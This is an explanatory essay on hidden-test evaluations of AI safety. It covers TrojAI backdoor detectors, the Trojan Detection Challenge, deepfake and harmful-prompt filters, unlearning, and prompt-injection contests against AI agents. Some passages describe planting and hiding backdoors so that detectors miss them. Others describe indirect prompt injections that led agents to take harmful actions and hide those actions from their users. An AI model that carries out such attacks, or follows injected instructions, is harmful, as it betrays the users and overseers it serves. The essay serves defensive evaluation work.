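Participants who build on a commercial model can't say what its developer trained it on, so even a careful paper from king001 could not have settled whether GPT-5.2 had seen the old questions. When the model itself is being tested, the developer is the participant and has this information.

Suppose a developer's system refuses 485 of 500 dangerous requests, or 97%. With its input filter switched off, the model alone refuses 400. The developer's previous model, also without a filter, refused 395. The filter then accounts for nearly all of the improvement and the new safety training for little or none, so a rival that copied the training would gain little or nothing. Readers couldn't learn this from the 97% score alone, so a useful report needs results with each layer of protection removed in turn.

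The report should also give the number of harmless requests the system refused, because a system that refuses everything would score 100%. The developer should identify the exact version and settings it entered and say whether customers get the same ones. It should explain how it searched its training data for the test's public examples and close variants of them, and how many versions it tried before choosing one. Failures matter most to other developers, so the report should sort them by type and describe the remedies that did not work. If publishing the exact wording of a successful attack would help criminals, the developer can give it to the organisers alone.

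None of this requires the developer to publish its weights or training data. But outsiders have to take a closed developer's account on trust unless somebody can repeat the measurements. The developer would therefore have to keep the tested version available to the organisers for some time after the event, and let them turn the filter on and off separately, so that they could rerun at least the most important comparisons.

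## What did the TrojAI programme's hidden tests show about backdoor detectors?

The longest-running series of hidden tests on a safety property concerns backdoors, also called trojans. Suppose an attacker can alter the data used to train a model that reads road signs. The attacker pastes a small yellow square onto some pictures of stop signs and labels those pictures as speed limits. The model learns to read signs correctly, but it also learns that a yellow square means a speed limit. An ordinary accuracy test won't reveal this, because none of its pictures contain the square.

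Someone who buys or downloads a model seldom sees its training data, so they would need a detector that examines the finished model and estimates the probability that it contains a backdoor. In 2019 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced the TrojAI programme to develop such detectors. IARPA paid several research teams to build them, and NIST ran the tests. The test rounds ran from 2020 until late 2024, according to the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Outside teams could enter too, although IARPA had hoped more of the wider research community would take part.

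### A test set made of models

Each test item in TrojAI was a whole trained model, rather than a sentence or a picture as in most shared tasks. NIST and its partners built 19,264 models and put trojans in about half of them. Some were tiny networks that screened files for malware, and the largest were language models with 9 billion parameters. The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Teams received 1,000 labelled models to build their detectors, and NIST kept 100 more as a hidden test set and another 100 as a holdout set.

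For NIST's sequestered evaluation, each team packed its detector and all the software it needed into a container, a single file that runs the same way on different machines, and uploaded it. The test harness checked for new containers about every ten minutes and ran each one on a virtual machine without network access. Teams could submit roughly every 12 hours. A separate server ran containers on a few of the public training models so that teams could find crashes quickly.

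Reese and colleagues reject take-home tests, in which participants receive the test items, as in CheckThat!, because the programme wanted detectors that work without human help. Researchers might also spot a backdoor themselves by studying a model's inputs and outputs, which would show little about how well their software works. Without take-home tests, debugging was slow, because a team whose container failed to start had to rebuild it, upload it and wait for the next cycle.

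The harness also sent each team the logs from that team's runs, which could have leaked details of the hidden models. Comparing scores on the test and holdout sets therefore checked for leaks as well as overfitting.

### How the metric changed what teams worked on

The main metric in the early rounds was cross-entropy. The detector gives each model a probability of containing a trojan, and its loss on that model is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct answer. If it gives a trojaned model 90%, the loss is 0.11. If it gives a clean model 90%, the loss is 2.30, and at 99.9% the loss is 6.91. The detector's score is its average loss over all models, so lower is better. A detector that always gives 50% scores 0.693, and NIST set the target at half of that, 0.3465.

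Because confident mistakes were penalised so heavily, teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities. In a 2022 round on models that screen PDF files, one team submitted a detector that gave only two probabilities, 0 and 0.92. It had the best cross-entropy of the round, 0.147. Another of the team's detectors was better at telling trojaned models from clean ones but had a worse cross-entropy, 0.244.

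NIST eventually changed its main metric to ROC-AUC (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The two-answer detector had an AUC of 0.958 and its rival 0.992, which reverses their order under the earlier metric. AUC is suitable for comparing methods, but a buyer also needs to choose the score above which to flag a model, and AUC doesn't set that threshold.

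### Did teams overfit the hidden test set?

Five containers from four teams met the target on the test set in the June 2020 round, and NIST then ran them on the holdout set. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) gives the results:

| Team | Cross-entropy on the holdout set | 95% margin of error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| IceTorch | 0.225 | 0.098 | 0.971 |
| IceTorch | 0.233 | 0.083 | 0.969 |
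| Perspecta | 0.281 | 0.117 | 0.920 |
| trojaicy | 0.399 | 0.123 | 0.895 |
| Cassandra-XF | 0.414 | 0.127 | 0.895 |

Three containers met the target again and two missed it. NIST concluded that the teams collectively hadn't overfitted the test set. IceTorch's scores support that conclusion because they beat the target by more than their margins of error. The other three scores are too close to the target to settle the question. NIST had picked these five containers because they did well on the test set, so some decline was likely by chance alone.

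Notes published with the code of Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, one of the strongest teams, give test and holdout scores for one submission in each of the next three rounds. Cross-entropy was 0.32 on the test set every time, and 0.38, 0.31 and 0.34 on the holdout sets. The 0.38 misses the target, but the average gap between test and holdout is only about 0.02, and AUC never differed by more than 0.02.

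Reese and colleagues ran teams' detectors on all the training, test and holdout models from the February 2021 image round. The first entry from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers did badly on all three sets. The next three did very well on the training models but poorly on both hidden sets, so they had overfitted the training data. The team's fifth entry did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and met the target. Another team, TrinitySRITrojAI, improved gradually on the hidden sets, and its last entry also lost some accuracy on the training models.

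None of the three teams whose graphs appear in the report did much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so they had not adapted their detectors much to the test set, even though they saw a score after every submission. This is good evidence that limiting submissions and sequestering the test set can keep scores accurate over several months. The evidence comes from one round, though, and NIST chose which teams to show.

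### Detectors that worked only on their own round

A detector can do equally well on the test and holdout sets and still fail on models that NIST built slightly differently. Reese and colleagues call this over-specialisation. To measure it, they took the detectors from each of three image rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) and ran them on the models from the other two.

Perspecta-PurdueRutgers's August detectors did well on the August models, badly on the December models (though slightly less so than most), and poorly on the February models. ARM-UCSD's December detectors did well on the December models but poorly on the August and February ones. Several of Perspecta-PurdueRutgers's December detectors also worked on the August models, but none worked well on the February ones. Its best February detectors did well on the February and August models and reasonably on the December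 ones. TrinitySRITrojAI's February detectors did well only on the February models.

Reese and colleagues count the broader results from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers as a success for the programme, but these results are less impressive than they look because by February the team had long had the August training models to work with. NIST also released old hidden sets for research, including the August holdout set, published as the *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*. Doing well on earlier rounds may only mean that a team kept its detector working on models it already knew. A buyer needs a detector that works on models built after the detector itself, and in this experiment no August or December detector did well on the February models.

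NIST could run that forward test easily because it held the containers. When the December round opened, Kulp-McDowall, a technical adviser to the programme, announced that NIST had automatically run the new test models through every container that teams were still sharing with it.

### Which backdoors the detectors missed

NIST varied the models in each round to study what made a backdoor hard to find. It changed the trigger's type and size, the network's design, the number of categories and the training method. Afterwards, Reese and colleagues trained a decision tree, a simple set of yes-or-no rules, to imitate each good detector, and used the tree to work out which of these settings most affected the detector's accuracy.

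A September 2022 analysis of one round covered 96 detectors from six teams, with an average AUC of 0.924. Some backdoors in that round responded to an Instagram-style filter that changes the whole picture, and others to a small coloured shape. When a poisoned model had no filter trigger, detection accuracy fell by more than 20%. The detectors correctly classified 87% of models with more than 15 categories but only 76% of those with fewer.

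The gaps were larger in some language rounds. In May 2021, the selected detectors correctly classified 47% of models with one kind of single-word trigger and 90% of the rest. In January 2022, they correctly classified 32% of models with one kind of phrase trigger and 86% of the rest. Every model with such a trigger contains a backdoor, so 32% accuracy means the detectors missed about two thirds of them. The detectors were good overall, with an average AUC of 0.88.

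An attacker can choose the trigger, so the worst of these figures matters more to a buyer than the average. A leaderboard showing only AUC would have hidden the problem, which NIST could find because it had built the models and knew what was in each one.

Explanations for other differences are less certain. In February 2021, detectors did worse on poisoned models with low accuracy, but in September 2022 they did worse on models with high accuracy. Reese and colleagues estimate that the settings they studied in the February 2021 round allowed about 900 million different models, of which they could analyse around 300. NIST had not balanced some settings in that round, such as how often the pictures contained fog or rain. It had balanced them by September 2022, so the later findings are more reliable.

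### Results across the rounds

The scores in the final report cover very different tasks. The scores below are for leading detectors in ten of the rounds, and the August 2024 figure is the average of the five best.

| Round | What the tested models did | Hidden test models | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | classified images | 100 | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | classified images | 288 | 0.93 |
| April 2021 | judged the sentiment of a text | 480 | 0.94 |
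| September 2021 | answered questions about a text | 360 | 0.92 |
| August 2022 | found objects in images | 144 | 0.96 |
| July 2023 | moved through a simple game world | 238 | 1.00 |
| November 2023 | screened Android apps for malware | 120 | 0.99 |
| April 2024 | generated text | 12 | 1.00 |
| August 2024 | analysed Windows malware | 462 | 0.72 |
| October 2024 | followed written instructions | 136 | below 0.60 |

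These figures can't show whether detectors improved over time, since the models changed from round to round. Reese and colleagues tried to measure progress by running detectors from earlier image rounds on the September 2022 models, but the old detectors couldn't load them because PyTorch, the software library used to build the models, had changed. Containers preserve a detector exactly as its team submitted it, which makes old results repeatable but leaves the detector unable to read newer files.

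The two language model rounds gave opposite results. In April 2024, four teams perfectly separated the trojaned models from the clean ones in a test of only 12 models. If half had trojans, a random ranking would do this about once in 924 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But 12 models can't represent many kinds of backdoor. Six months later, with 136 test models, every detector scored below 0.6, not far above guessing. Neither round had a holdout set. Teams had 12 labelled models to learn from in April and 11 in October, compared with 1,000 in the first image round.

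NIST could check the perfect scores using another 28,235 models it had trained but left out of the official sets, either because they were surplus or because they had failed its quality criteria. Twelve of the leftover language models had weaker backdoors, whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time. These could still matter, because an attacker whose model serves millions of people may not need a trigger that works every time. When Reese and colleagues ran the four detectors with perfect scores on these twelve models, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. A similar experiment on question-answering models was more encouraging, with a median drop in AUC of less than 0.05.

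The final report calls large language models an unsolved security problem, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be a topic or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. The October 2024 scores support this view, and the models in that round were far smaller than today's leading ones.

In its last year, the programme also tested software for removing backdoors. NIST scored the software by multiplying the share of the trigger's effect it removed by the share of the model's ordinary ability it preserved. If a trigger worked every time before treatment and 40% of the time afterwards, and the model kept 90% of its benchmark score, the result would be 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. On language models, the best team scored 0.52, while the example code that NIST supplied to all teams scored 0.45.

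### False alarms and faulty test models

Throughout the programme, detectors raised false alarms about clean models. A badly trained model that keeps mistaking one sign for another behaves much like a model with a backdoor. So does a good model when given an adversarial example, an input altered to fool it without any tampering during training. Some clean models also learn shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker could exploit like planted triggers. It is debatable whether flagging such a model is a mistake.

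NIST reduced the problem by using only accurate models and training them to resist adversarial examples. This made the test a fairer measure of whether detectors could find backdoors, but it also made the models more accurate and robust than many that a buyer would encounter.

The proportion of trojaned models was also unrealistic. Suppose a company scans 1,000 downloaded models, 10 of which have backdoors. A detector that catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 10% of clean models will raise 9 correct alarms and 99 false ones. If half the models were trojaned, 9 out of 10 of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

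In the March 2021 round on sentiment, the organisers mistakenly presented some poisoned models as clean. Teams also solved that round almost immediately, and Reese and colleagues left it out of their analysis of what made backdoors hard to find.

NIST warns in the leaderboard's documentation that the results "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality" and apply only to the dataset in question. The experiments on over-specialisation and weak backdoors support this. The warning matters more now that the released models have become a public benchmark. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), for example, reports its own detector's scores on TrojAI data.

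### When participants build the backdoors

The TrojAI organisers planted the backdoors themselves, and sometimes tested a round against existing detectors to make the round harder. Before the November 2023 round on Android malware, they found that one known method scored 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one type of attack. Teams still reached 0.99. But nobody had a reason to keep inventing new ways to hide a backdoor, as a real attacker would.

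The Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2022, gave participants that reason. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70 teams made 1,210 submissions. In the detection track, participants downloaded the test networks and uploaded their answers, the kind of take-home test that NIST had rejected. The organisers made the backdoors hard to find by starting from clean networks and changing them as little as possible. The best existing detector they tried scored an AUC of 0.737, and the winning team scored 0.9998.

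Participants could predict with 98.6% accuracy which wrong answer a backdoor produced, but marking the trigger's position and shape was harder. The winner's overlap with the true area was 28.4%, compared with 6.6% for the best existing method. A buyer who wants to repair a model, not just reject it, would need this information.

Another track asked participants to act as attackers. Each team trained 200 networks to recognise handwritten digits, with backdoors that had to work more than 97% of the time. The organisers then ran three known detectors on the networks. A team's score was the highest AUC any detector achieved, so lower was better. Standard backdoors scored 0.941 and the organisers' own evasive ones scored 0.739. The three winning teams scored between 0.493 and 0.542.

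This metric rewarded attackers for pushing a detector's AUC below 0.5, but a detector with an AUC of 0.3 is still informative, because reversing its predictions gives an AUC of 0.7. The scores therefore overstated how hard some of the winning backdoors were to detect. Mazeika and colleagues found that the winners still beat the organisers' backdoors after allowing for this.

For the final round, the organisers used the method of NJUST, one of the winning teams, to build 1,000 new networks, half of them with backdoors. The three existing detectors they tried scored 0.603, 0.498 and 0.490. Two participating teams then built new detectors that scored 1.00.

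That is encouraging for defenders, but they had the advantage of moving second. The attackers had designed their backdoors against particular detectors and couldn't respond to the new ones. IUB, one of the two teams with perfect scores, trained a classifier directly on the networks' internal numbers. This requires labelled examples of networks with and without backdoors, which a buyer facing a new attack wouldn't have. The networks were also small. Work in theoretical cryptography by Goldwasser and colleagues suggests that an attacker could plant backdoors that no practical detector can find. A fairer contest would let attackers and defenders take turns over several rounds and score each side against its opponents' latest work.

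The 2023 challenge moved to large language models. The organisers planted triggers that made a model produce particular harmful outputs, told participants those outputs, and asked them to recover the triggers. The best teams scored about 0.16 out of 1 for recovering the planted text, roughly what they could have scored by submitting random sentences in the style of the example triggers. They were much more successful at finding other inputs that produced the same outputs. Finding such an input shows that the model can be made to misbehave, but not whether anyone planted a backdoor in it.

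## What have other safety shared tasks and competitions found?

TrojAI's detectors often failed on models from another round. Detectors for other kinds of harm have had similar trouble with new data. A contest on fake videos was an early and very public example.

### Deepfakes from an unfamiliar source

In December 2019 Facebook, now Meta, launched the Deepfake Detection Challenge with other companies and several universities. Entrants wrote software to recognise deepfakes, which in this contest were mostly videos where a program had replaced one person's face with another's. They trained it on about 119,000 ten-second clips of paid actors. Scores on the public leaderboard were based on 4,000 clips, and the organisers then ran the entrants' code on 10,000 hidden clips to decide the winners.

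In Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), the best of the 2,114 entrants on the public leaderboard had an accuracy of 82.56%, and the winner on the hidden set had 65.18%. People often sum this up as a fall in accuracy from 83% to 65%, but the two figures belong to different models. The winning model had ranked fourth on the public leaderboard, and the next four finishers had ranked 37th, 6th, 10th and 17th.

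Some of this reshuffling may reflect overfitting to the public scores, but the hidden set was also a different kind of test. Half of its clips came from the organisers' own collection, with new actors, and half came from the internet. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) reports that the winner's log loss, the measure that TrojAI called cross-entropy, was 0.20 on the organisers' clips. On the internet clips it was 0.66, only slightly better than the 0.69 that answering "50%" every time would give.

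Together, the two sources give a rough upper limit on the winning model's accuracy on the internet clips. If a video counts as fake when the model puts the probability above 50%, each wrong answer incurs a loss of at least 0.69, so the winner was wrong on at most 29% of the organisers' clips. Its overall accuracy was 65%, so it was right on at most about 59% of the internet clips, compared with 50% for random guessing. The dataset paper reports more encouraging results: the best models reached an AUC of 0.734 on internet videos, and models that did well on the organisers' clips tended to do better on the internet videos too.

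Later challenges showed some progress. In *DFGC 2022*, 25 teams entered the detection track and eight completed the final test on private data. Most of their detectors missed fakes more often than they raised false alarms. The organisers attributed this to types of fake that were new to the detectors.

The SAFE challenge of 2025 used a hidden test set with videos from 13 generators, but the scores that teams saw during the contest covered only six of them. Twelve teams made more than 600 submissions. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection* (Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball et al., 2026) found that detectors transferred surprisingly well to the other seven generators. They did worse after ordinary processing such as resizing and recompression, which happens to most videos shared online. The final test set included the videos used for the public scores, so it was a weaker check than an entirely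 new set.

*Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (Hopf, Timofte and colleagues, 2026) describes an image contest that focused on damaged pictures. The contest drew 337 participants and 57 final submissions. Teams had 24 hours with the public test images and could submit once. The organisers then ran the top seven systems on a private set that added one method of making fakes and two kinds of damage.

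All seven teams did worse on the private set. The winner's AUC hardly changed, from 0.922 to 0.917, but the seventh-placed team's fell from 0.842 to 0.762. The team with the best public score dropped to third. Hopf and colleagues saw no sign that anyone had tuned a system on the public test images, and the added difficulty of the private set could explain the lower scores. But every image came from the same collection of celebrity videos, so the private set did not repeat the hardest part of the 2020 test.

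### Filters for harmful prompts

ArGuard 2026 included a test of filters that flag harmful Arabic prompts before a language model answers them. The organisers released the test prompts on 1 August and closed the evaluation on 6 August, according to ACL's *ArGuard 2026 Shared Task at ArabicNLP 2026* (2026). The overview paper, *ArGuard Shared Task* (Alam, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), reports that 35 teams took part across two subtasks on prompts and two on hateful memes.

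| Subtask | Submissions | Best macro F1 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the prompt safe? | 22 | 0.984 | 0.592 |
| Which of seven kinds of harm does it concern? | 17 | 0.790 | 0.687 |
| Is the meme hateful? | 16 | 0.823 | 0.678 |
| Which of ten labels fit the meme? | 11 | 0.419 | 0.295 |

Alam and colleagues conclude that sorting harm into types is much harder than detecting it. A detection score of 0.984 depended on a single choice of training data, so it doesn't show that detection is almost solved.

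All the official training prompts came from one collection, and about 80% of them were unsafe. The organisers took 5,981 of the 7,809 test prompts from a second collection, AraSafe, and only 49% of all test prompts were unsafe. They also named AraSafe as an example of outside data that teams could use. The winners, Khairallah and Zubiaga (2026), added 7,607 safe prompts from AraSafe to their training data (*AK_QMUL at ArGuard Shared Tasks*). Without those prompts, the same system scored 0.624 and flagged 6,426 test prompts as unsafe, when only 3,851 were.

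Khairallah and Zubiaga blame the changed balance between safe and unsafe prompts. That probably explains much of the difference, since another team that adjusted its cut-off for the new balance reached 0.863. But the winning system also learned what AraSafe prompts look like from the added prompts, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. A company that installs a filter won't have thousands of labelled examples from its next group of users, so 0.624 may be nearer to what it should expect from a system trained only on the official data.

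The test set may also not have been fully hidden. Khairallah and Zubiaga started from 12,077 AraSafe prompts, removed any that matched a test prompt, and kept 7,607. If all 5,981 AraSafe test prompts had been among the original 12,077, at most 6,096 could have remained. Either the organisers took many of their test prompts from another part of AraSafe, or the matching missed some copies. Organisers can avoid this doubt by excluding the test set's source from the permitted training data.

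Combining two collections with different categories caused another problem. The organisers relabelled AraSafe's prompts, turning "illegal activities" into "bullying" and "other harmful content" into "self-harm", and acknowledged after the contest that some of these matches were poor. The winning system found only 44% of the test prompts labelled as bullying. Khairallah and Zubiaga observe that nearly all of this weakness was in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, rather than the dialects. They suspect overlap between categories, but the relabelling explains the result at least as well. The organisers had moved 476 prompts into the bullying category, and the system had no way to learn that a question about some other crime should count as bullying.

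### Unsafe reasoning

PAN's 2026 task on reasoning tested filters at a later point. Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning can contain dangerous instructions even if the answer is a polite refusal. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) announced three kinds of query: openly harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, and harmless questions that contain alarming words, which reveal whether a filter reacts to vocabulary alone. The best of seven teams scored 0.75.

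The hidden test set had 2,832 items, and human annotators labelled each piece of reasoning both as a whole and step by step. The baseline scored 0.57 on whole pieces, and three of the seven teams scored lower. On individual steps, the best score was 0.31 and the baseline scored 0.24. Participants were also supposed to judge the models' final answers, but the published ranking covers only the reasoning.

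PAN's *Reasoning Trajectory Detection 2026* (2026) reports that strong validation scores often fell on the hidden test, where the data differed in several ways. About 15% of the training items were unsafe, compared with 55% of the test items, and only 40% of the test queries were mostly in English. As with ArGuard, nobody can say how much each change contributed. *TRACE* (2026), a separate benchmark, supports the view that reasoning is hard to judge. Of the 18 models it tested as safety judges, 14 did best on prompts, and reasoning was the hardest material overall. However, other language models wrote the benchmark's labels, so some apparent mistakes may be labelling errors.

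PAN's main metric discourages flagging everything. A detector that called every item unsafe would have a macro F1 of about 0.35, because it would score zero on the safe class. The step score is much easier to exploit. If one of four reasoning steps is unsafe, a detector that flags all four makes one correct flag and three false ones and misses nothing, so its F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 × 1 + 3) = 0.4.

Under PAN's published formula, a detector that flags every step scores at least the share of steps that are unsafe, which is 0.25 in this example. Across the test set, 30.9% of steps were unsafe. Such a detector would score about 0.31 or more, at least matching the best team, unless the share of unsafe steps differs greatly between long and short pieces of reasoning. Running this simple baseline would have shown that the step scores mean very little.

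### Hallucinations

SHROOM is a series of shared tasks on detecting hallucinations, the fluent but false or unsupported statements that language models produce. It began in 2024 with English text and has since covered scientific writing and question answering in several languages. The fourth edition, SHROOM-Visions, covered models that answer questions about images. Competing systems had to mark the exact characters that were wrong in each answer and name the type of error, such as inventing an object or miscounting.

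Mickus (2026) explained in *Second Call for Participation* that existing tests depend on the quirks of particular models and quickly become obsolete. The organisers therefore had people write some of the faulty answers. These 1,600 human-written items appeared only in the hidden test set, which had 4,800 items and also included answers from five models.

*Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 623 submissions from 27 teams. One metric divides the number of characters that both the system and the annotators marked by the number that either marked. If the annotators mark 20 characters and the system marks 30, including 15 of the same ones, the score is 15/35, or 0.43. The best average across the four languages was 0.51. On the two other metrics, which also use the system's confidence, the best averages were 0.58 without error types and 0.46 with them. These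 scores were 30 to 40 points above the baselines, but Vázquez and colleagues still consider fine-grained detection difficult.

They also reranked the systems on repeated random samples of the test items. On the metric with error types, the leading English system ranked anywhere from first to tenth in 95% of the samples, so a fifth-place system may well have been as good as the winner's.

The human-written items are a useful but imperfect substitute for model answers. Vázquez and colleagues compared rankings using a correlation that is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Rankings on the human-written items had correlations of 0.86 to 0.97 with rankings on model answers that the organisers had selected to include more of the rarer errors. The correlations were lower, from 0.58 to 0.91, with a random sample of model answers, which is closest to what users of those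 five models would see. Only later editions can show whether the human-written items also predict performance on future models.

The metric in this task over-rewarded systems that flagged too little. Between 15.5% and 25.5% of the test answers, depending on the language, contained no hallucination, and a system got a perfect score on these by flagging nothing. But systems left 31% to 46% of answers unflagged. One participant submitted a paper about this problem instead of a system, and Vázquez and colleagues now suggest separately scoring how well systems recognize answers with no hallucination.

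### Making a model forget

SemEval-2025 Task 4 scored unlearning, which changes a finished model to try to remove specific text while leaving everything else in place. Developers sometimes find that a model has memorised private or copyrighted text, and retraining it without that text is very expensive.

The organisers, led by researchers at Amazon, trained two small open models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, to memorise 1,387 documents. These were invented short stories, invented biographies with details such as phone numbers, and real biographies from Wikipedia. Participants had to make the models forget half of the documents and retain the other half.

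In *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025) asked participants for code that makes a model unlearn documents. They ran the code on private documents within a time limit and tested the resulting models. The code had to see the text it was meant to remove, but participants with access to the documents could have trained a fresh model on only the ones to keep and submitted that instead. The task received more than 100 submissions from 24 teams.

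The final score was the average of three numbers:

- The task score combined 12 measurements of whether the model could complete the documents or answer questions about them. It rewarded failure on the documents to be forgotten and success on the others. The organisers used a harmonic mean, which is low if any one measurement is low.
- The membership score tested for traces of the forgotten text. If a membership test can tell forgotten biographies from ones the model never saw with an AUC of *a*, the score is 1 − 2 × |*a* − 0.5|. It is 1 when the test does no better than guessing and 0 when it always succeeds or is always wrong.
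- General ability was the share of correct answers on MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice questions.

Results for three teams on the larger model show why the task needed all three:

| Team | Task score | Membership score | General ability | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AILS-NTUA (first) | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 |
| ZJUKLAB (second) | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 |
| SHA256 (disqualified) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 |

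SHA256 would have won if the organisers had ranked models only by the average of the three scores. Its model had forgotten the documents very thoroughly, but its general ability had fallen from 0.494 to 0.275, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four choices. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) reports the loss as 46%. The organisers had foreseen this and excluded any model that kept less than 75% of its original ability.

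ZJUKLAB's model could hardly reproduce the forgotten text, but its membership score of 0.048 means the test could separate forgotten from unseen biographies almost perfectly. Ramakrishna and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the information remained. The score could also mean that unlearning pushed the model so far away from the biographies that it treated them as far less likely than ordinary writing. The score can't distinguish these explanations, but in either case an attacker could use it to tell which texts somebody had wanted to remove. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) argues that membership scores and measures of overlapping text are not enough to show that a model has forgotten something.

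The winning method had problems too. Its model lost about a tenth of its general ability and scored only about 0.5 on completing the stories and real biographies it was supposed to keep. After the contest, the organisers learned that it produced gibberish in response to certain prompts. Their overview concluded that the task was still open. They also hadn't tested whether a little further training would bring the forgotten text back, as researchers have found it does with many unlearning methods. The results therefore show that some programs can suppress text on the prompts the organisers tried, which is less than a person asking a company to erase their data would want.

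### When the participants are the attackers

Leading AI developers rarely enter shared tasks like these. None appears by name among the teams in the PAN, ArGuard or SHROOM-Visions results, although some teams built their systems on the developers' models. Facebook's researchers entered the deepfake challenge that their company had organised. They were not eligible for prizes, and technical problems kept their last entry out of the final ranking.

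In attack competitions, the participants write the tests, and the developers only have to provide access to their models. The AI security company Gray Swan AI has run two large public contests of this kind on AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. Participants tried to make the agents break their rules, either by talking to them directly or by indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the agent reads. They didn't know which model they were attacking.

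| | 2025 contest | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | about 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | more than 62,000 | 8,648 |

The 2025 contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), ran for a month. The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored it, and some developers supplied models not yet released. An automated judge made the first decision on each claimed success, and experts from the government institutes heard appeals. Every model failed repeatedly. Direct attacks succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect attacks in 27.1%.

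*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the later contest, which counted only indirect attacks. In nearly all scenarios, for an attack to succeed, the agent also had to hide what it had done from its user. In most scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged whether its reply revealed anything about it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

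Agents didn't necessarily become safer after the earlier contest, even though these rates are much lower than its 27.1%. The later contest had a harder goal and different scenarios, and it divided successes by attempts instead of sessions. Participants could make several attempts before asking for a verdict. Dividing successes by the 67,634 attacks submitted for judging raises the overall rate from 3.2% to 12.8%. The developers have since released newer models.

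The rates may also overstate the danger in ordinary use, because participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks. That is true with respect to what attackers know, but a contest with a few hundred people can't show the most a better attacker could achieve. Successes kept accumulating at a steady rate until the end, so the participants had not run out of ideas.

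In both contests, many attacks that worked on one model also worked on others. In 2025, attacks that beat the more resistant models usually worked on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. The organisers collected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some not in the contest. Most models failed in nearly every scenario within 10 to 100 tries. Dziemian and colleagues found general approaches that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and against several families of models.

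Dziemian and colleagues also found 95 attacks that worked on one of the Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download, but on none of the closed models. They published those 95, gave each developer the attacks against its own models, and shared the full set only with the British and American institutes. They warn that participants could adapt an approach that had worked elsewhere, so the results may overstate how well attacks transfer on their own.

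More capable models were not reliably more resistant to attacks in either contest. An agent that refuses everything also scores well on attack success rate, as it would on refusal rate. Organisers could easily copy SemEval's minimum for general ability by giving each agent the same tasks without an attack and excluding any agent that fails too many.

Smaller contests can check every success more carefully. The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge, a 2026 contest with 307 active participants and $5,000 in prizes, began with an automatic evaluator. In *Feedback on Final Evaluation*, meganomaly (2026) announced on behalf of the organisers that people would rerun the best attacks and count only failures that happened again. A participant asked in reply which software version and numerical precision they would use, because either can change a model's answer even when its settings are deterministic.

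## Which safety properties can a hidden test measure, and which can it not?

Shared tasks were developed to test skills, where the average result matters most and nobody is trying to make the system fail. A speech recogniser that gets 97% of words right is useful, but a chatbot that gives a poison recipe to 3% of the people who ask for one is dangerous. Safety properties differ from skills in several ways, and hiding the test set helps with some of these differences, does nothing about others and makes a few worse.

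### Rare failures

Suppose a model fails on each request with probability *p*, and the requests are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* requests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find how large *p* could be after a clean run, testers usually look for the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

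*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model handles n test requests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 requests without a failure, the bound is 0.1%. If the model gets a million such requests a day, that bound still allows 1,000 failures a day. Lowering it to one failure a day would take three million requests without a failure.

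Hiding the requests stops a developer from fixing only the requests in the test, but it doesn't change this arithmetic. Hidden tests also tend to be small, because secret items are expensive to write and become less useful each time they are used. Zero failures on 120 items, the size of each of ARC Prize's two hidden sets, rules out only failure rates above about 2.5%. The formula also gives too low a bound when requests resemble each other. If a test has 30 rewordings of each of 100 scenarios, and the model treats all rewordings of a scenario alike, the 3,000 requests count as 100 trials and the bound is 3%.

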